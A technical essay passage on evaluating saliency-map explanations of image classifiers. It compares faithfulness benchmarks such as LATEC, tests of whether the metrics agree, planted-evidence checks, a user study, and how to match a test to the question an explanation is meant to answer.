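Nobody has directly measured where the gain from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad comes from, so it has to be inferred from separate experiments. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Averaging squared gradients prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, so the maps become smoother as well as unsigned. Squaring alone helped only slightly, so most of the gain must come from averaging the squares.

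With 90% of the pixels removed, blur could account for the squared maps' entire advantage over a random choice of pixels. Removing a random rectangle on CUB-200 left 5.3% accuracy, about the same as the 5.2% left by the best squared map on Birdsnap. Blur probably cannot account for the whole advantage with 10% removed, because the squared and variance maps on Birdsnap lowered accuracy 17 to 21 points more than a random choice of pixels did, while a rectangle on CUB-200 lowered it only 10 points more. A small rectangle often misses the bird, so the remaining advantage suggests that the squared maps also remove pixels in the right place.

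These comparisons are rough because the datasets contain different numbers of species, and the CUB-200 networks were pretrained on ImageNet while the Birdsnap networks started from random weights. The pixels removed using a squared map also form a less solid region than a rectangle, so the squared map may benefit less from the shape of the removed area. Even removing the pixels that cover the bird shows only that the map highlights the bird, which an object detector would also do without any access to the classifier.

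A better control would give each photograph the squared map of another photograph. The holes would be just as smooth and large but would no longer match the image. The gap between the results for matched and mismatched maps would measure what the map contributes beyond its shape. If birds tend to be in the middle of the picture, the mismatched maps would also tend to highlight the middle, which makes this a stricter control than a random rectangle.

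## Whether the tests agree with one another

The retraining test of Hooker and colleagues ranked squared and variance maps far above SmoothGrad, while the infilling test of Rong and colleagues nearly reversed that order. Many other tests exist. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications with measures for evaluating explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. If these measures disagree, the choice of test can determine which method looks best.

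In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues examined whether the metrics agree, using reliability tests from psychometrics, which can check, for example, whether exam questions rank candidates consistently. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, they found that saliency metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity. Later studies ran more tests on more maps.

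### Eleven measures of faithfulness on the same maps

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues introduced LATEC, a benchmark that applies 20 measures to 17 saliency methods. They published 326,790 maps and 378,000 scores. The image part covers ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and aerial photographs, with three networks for each. Eleven of the measures concern faithfulness, six stability and three complexity. The table shows how five of the methods rank among the 17 on some of the faithfulness measures.

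| Measure | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation | Expected Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 11 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Infidelity | 10 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Subtractive test | 9 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| ROAD (removal with infilling) | 13 | 12 | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| Additive test | 15 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Average over all eleven | 10.7 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

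Guided Backpropagation ranked first on one measure and last on another. Its average rank is almost the same as Integrated Gradients', so someone choosing by the average would treat the two as interchangeable. But Guided Backpropagation beat Integrated Gradients on five measures and lost to it on six, often by a wide margin.

On ResNet-50, the ranks that a method received from different faithfulness measures had an average standard deviation of 3.35. Ranking the 14 methods at random would give about 4. Klein and colleagues also tested whether each method's ranks varied significantly less than random ones. For the faithfulness measures, they did in 67% of the combinations of dataset and network for the gradient, 33% for Integrated Gradients, 22% for Guided Backpropagation, and 44% on average across all methods.

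Klein and colleagues left SmoothGrad out of the ranking because, in a separate experiment, it made maps more concentrated but did not substantially improve their faithfulness or stability.

Tests can agree because they share a flaw. The three complexity measures agreed in every combination, yet Klein and colleagues doubt them most. These measures gave Grad-CAM's smooth patches higher complexity scores than the scattered pixels of Integrated Gradients, because they treat every pixel separately, regardless of whether the bright ones are connected.

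### Maps that should come last

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, looked for measures that duplicate each other. They applied 14 measures to nine saliency methods and three dummy maps: random values, an edge filter and a blob in the centre. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third. For each pair of measures, they compared the two rankings of the methods using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. They called two measures potentially redundant if τ was above 0.9, which means that the measures put more than 95% of pairs of methods in the same order.

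Two measures of complexity nearly duplicated each other, with τ between 0.94 and 1, and so did two measures of stability, with τ between 0.88 and 1. No two faithfulness measures were significantly correlated on all the networks and datasets.

The same faithfulness measure could also give different rankings when the replacement value changed. For pixel flipping, a subtractive test, some pairs of replacement values gave rankings with τ below 0.2. Selectivity, which removes square patches instead of pixels, gave much more consistent rankings, with τ above 0.85 for every pair.

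No faithfulness measure consistently placed all three dummy maps near the bottom. Both pixel flipping and selectivity ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, so even the measure that was steady across replacements failed this check. Stassin and colleagues expected the other two dummies to do badly as well, which is too strict, because a blob in the centre covers the object in many ImageNet photographs and an edge filter picks out details that a classifier may use. If a real method ranks below either of them, the fault may lie with the method and not the measure. The random map is unrelated to the image, so a sound measure should rank it low.

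### The same methods on three architectures

A 2026 workshop benchmark by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared eleven methods on ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text. It used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets, and scored only correctly classified images. These are some of the ImageNet results for ResNet-50:

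| Method | Additive test (higher is better) | Subtractive test (lower is better) | Information curve (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.402 | 0.087 | 0.477 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.621 | 0.075 | 0.773 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.422 | 0.083 | 0.350 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.545 | 0.086 | 0.196 |
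| Guided Backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.619 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.724 | 0.081 | 0.575 |

Of the eleven methods, Grad-CAM was the best on the additive test and the worst on the subtractive one. SmoothGrad had the best infidelity score and the worst stability score. But the infidelity scores hardly differ, and they are hard to interpret because Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. Infidelity is meant to check the size and sign of a map's predictions, and rescaling changes both.

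In results averaged over ImageNet and the medical datasets, SmoothGrad ranked 1st on ResNet-50, 11th on ViT-Base and 7th on CLIP. On the same three networks, Integrated Gradients ranked 8th, 9th and 5th, and Guided Backpropagation ranked 6th, 4th and 8th. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the architecture, but Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over well between networks.

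The overall ranks in the workshop benchmark, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, are too unreliable to settle this. They run up to 12, although there are only eleven methods. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM has the best average rank in the main paper (2.67), but Guided Backpropagation has the best in the supplement (3.83). The supplement also gives identical results for the accuracy-based and probability-based information curves, so the average counts one result twice.

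The transformer results for Guided Backpropagation also need careful interpretation. On ImageNet, its additive, subtractive and information-curve scores are identical to the plain gradient's on both ViT-Base and CLIP. This is expected because Guided Backpropagation only changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, and these networks use a smooth function called GELU instead.

### Noisy instruments or different claims

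The tests may disagree because they all measure the same quantity, faithfulness, imperfectly. If so, researchers should find out which tests are reliable and average only those results.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega propose another reading in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, from November 2026. Faithfulness means that an explanation is accurate, and accuracy can be checked only against a definite claim. A heatmap does not come with one. The tests fill the gap in different ways:

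| Claim read into the map | Tests of it |
|---|---|
| Its values predict how the score changes | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| The score depends on the highlighted features | Subtractive test, PGI |
| The highlighted features are enough, or the rest do not matter | Additive test, PGU |

They describe each test by three choices:

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

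Here e is the explanation, ν supplies the altered images ω to compare with the original, ℓ scores the model's response to each, and 𝒜 combines the results into one number. In the additive test, for example, ν supplies images with the top-ranked pixels restored, ℓ is the class score and 𝒜 is the mean. In faithfulness correlation, ν selects random sets of pixels, ℓ pairs each predicted change with the actual one, and 𝒜 is a correlation. Retraining tests don't fit the scheme, because they change the model as well as the image.

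An example with four features shows how one map can pass one test and fail another. The score is 20 when all four are shown, and hiding one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. If only two are shown, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Three maps then compete:

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity, hiding one feature (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two are shown (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two are hidden (higher is better) |
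|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map does best on one test. The first map exactly predicts the drop from removing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce only 1 of the 20 points. Every score is exact, so better measurement could not remove the disagreement between the tests.

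The example proves that such conflicts can happen, but not that they explain the benchmark results. If they did, tests of the same claim should agree better than tests of different claims, but the LATEC ranks of all 17 methods suggest the opposite. The rank correlation is 0.81 between the additive and subtractive tests, which check different claims, but only 0.22 between infidelity and faithfulness correlation, which check the same claim. It is −0.18 between the subtractive test and ROAD, which both remove highlighted pixels but fill the gaps differently. With 17 methods, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 0.48 or below −0.48 about one time in twenty, so the last two pairs show no detectable agreement.

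Even the high figure does not hold everywhere. Kowsar and colleagues found a correlation of −0.15 between the additive and subtractive tests on ResNet-50, so the details of a test evidently affect its result at least as much as the claim it checks.

Shanklin and colleagues count the choice of altered images as part of the claim, but they leave open whether the replacement value is also part of it or only a matter of measurement. That depends on what is being asked. If a doctor asks how the score would change if a lesion were healthy tissue, the replacement value is part of the claim, and replacing the lesion with a black square tests a different claim. If someone only wants to know whether the model uses a region, black and white replacements are two attempts to measure the same thing, and a τ below 0.2 between them is measurement error. The claim therefore has to be chosen before a test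 can be validated for it.

### Planted evidence

Validation is easiest when the right answer is known by construction, as with the irrelevant tile d in the four-tile model. For trained networks, researchers usually plant the evidence in the images. When Bykov and colleagues pasted digits into images, SmoothGrad's highlights fell near the digit clearly more often than those of the gradient or Integrated Gradients, but the three methods differed little in a perturbation test on the same images.

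SmoothGrad was not necessarily the most faithful, because planting evidence determines what a network could usefully learn, not what it did learn. Kim and colleagues' network, for example, responded to a useless patch, so a faithful map had to highlight it. Before counting an omission or addition as a map's error, researchers should check whether the network uses the planted evidence. If every training photograph of one class had a watermark, for instance, they can add the watermark to other photographs. If that doesn't raise the class's score, the network never learned the shortcut, and a faithful map would not highlight the watermark.

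*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* avoids the problem by controlling which parts of the input can reach the output, but it does not establish the correct values for the parts that can. Such a coarse test may also fail to distinguish between methods, as happened with the gradient and Guided Backpropagation on Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs.

Results on artificial images may not carry over to photographs. In You's comparison, sampled Shapley values had a large lead over Integrated Gradients on ImageNet that almost disappeared on artificial birds, although the two tests also altered the images differently. The evidence planted in artificial images tends to be compact and in one place, while a photograph of a dog contains fur, ears, an outline and surroundings, any of which might be enough for the classifier to identify it. A method that finds a pasted digit could still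 miss half of the redundant evidence in a photograph.

### What people can do with the maps

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared the metrics with a practical outcome. Each of the 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw maps from only one of three methods, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 trials, participants looked at three photographs of one class with their maps, estimated how often ResNet-50 classified that class correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

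| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive test (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Subtractive test (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

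Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics, but people estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM. In predictions about single photographs, Grad-CAM's lead was significant only over LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups, so asking people which maps they liked would not have shown which helped them more.

The differences in ability are small, and no group worked without maps, so the study can't show whether any of the maps helped. It is good evidence that a win on these metrics does not guarantee more useful maps, but weaker evidence about which metric predicts usefulness. Kares and colleagues found that people were more accurate in trials where the maps had better subtractive scores and in trials where more of the map lay on the object. Each relationship held for two of the three methods. But the metrics varied over only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed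 for differences between people but not for some classes being easier to judge, so one or two easy classes could create such a pattern.

They treated a lower sparseness score as better, which probably explains why they were puzzled that higher scores went with better estimates. The software they used measures sparseness with the Gini index, as Stassin and colleagues describe, and a higher Gini index means a more concentrated map. If higher scores are treated as better, the result is what they had expected, and Guided Backpropagation scores best on five metrics instead of four.

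### Better overlap is not better faithfulness

Researchers often use a saliency map's overlap with an annotated object as a substitute for faithfulness because it is easy to measure. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues tested this substitution on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. They trained one ResNet-50 normally to recognise three types of tumour, and another with an extra penalty that encourages the Grad-CAM map to move with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. They did not use the tumour outlines to train either network.

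| Average over five groups of patients | Normal training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Additive test (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Subtractive test (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole segments (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Overlap clearly improved, but of the scores on the three faithfulness tests, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. A large gain in overlap can therefore occur without a consistent gain in faithfulness. Akter and colleagues used one dataset, one saliency method and one random seed, and the differences in the faithfulness scores are about as large as the variation between patient groups, so the study doesn't show that the penalty leaves faithfulness unchanged in general.

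The dataset also shows why the two can differ. Earlier work found that a classifier can predict the tumour type in these scans from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the slice. For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate, but the map's brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in less than 13% of scans. If the networks relied on the surrounding anatomy, those maps were accurate, and training the maps to overlap more with the tumour would have hidden that reliance.

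### Matching the test to the use

A shortcut is a feature that the classifier's score depends on but should not, such as a watermark, a ruler beside a skin lesion or snow behind a husky. A saliency map can suggest where to look for one, but the dependence should be tested directly. The first step is to replace the suspected region in many images and compare the drop in score with the drop from replacing similar regions elsewhere, as the mammography audit does for lesions. The second is to add the feature to images of other classes, which shows whether it can raise the score without the real object. Planting a shortcut beforehand helps check that the saliency method would reveal one of that kind. Overlap with the object is the wrong measure here, because it gives a low rating to a map that exposes the shortcut. A retraining test mainly shows whether the feature is informative in the dataset,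 which is usually already known.

Before comparing two saliency methods, one should decide what claim the maps are meant to support. If people will read the values as predicted changes in the model's output, a perturbation test with regions of realistic size is appropriate. If they will only look at the brightest areas, the subtractive and additive tests fit better. The results of these two tests should be reported separately, because Grad-CAM ranks first on one and last on the other for ResNet-50, and an average would hide this. Stassin and colleagues advise using pixel-based tests only to compare methods with similar maps, such as two gradient methods, because grainy maps usually score better than smooth ones on these tests. It is therefore safer to compare Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad than to compare either with Grad-CAM. Both methods should get the same amount of computation,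 and their ranking should hold across several replacement values, none of which is a baseline used by either method.

Averages over a dataset do little to justify a single decision, because a method that is right for most images may be wrong for this one. The person affected also needs an answer to a particular question. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "Why dog?". They find that existing faithfulness measures mostly address the first question. A test for the second should track the difference between the two logits, because a patch of fur that raises both equally doesn't explain the choice between them.

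Shanklin and colleagues use the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit to show how much the purpose of an explanation matters. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The Shapley ranking makes sense if the notice is meant to divide responsibility for the refusal, but not if it is meant to tell the applicant which correction or change would help most.

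To explain the decision on a single image, a test should hide each candidate region, alone and in combination with others, and report whether the decision changes. If the model labelled a scan malignant, the test should replace the hidden regions with tissue that the model would label benign. A patient can then learn whether the label would have been different without the highlighted patch, which a benchmark average can't show.
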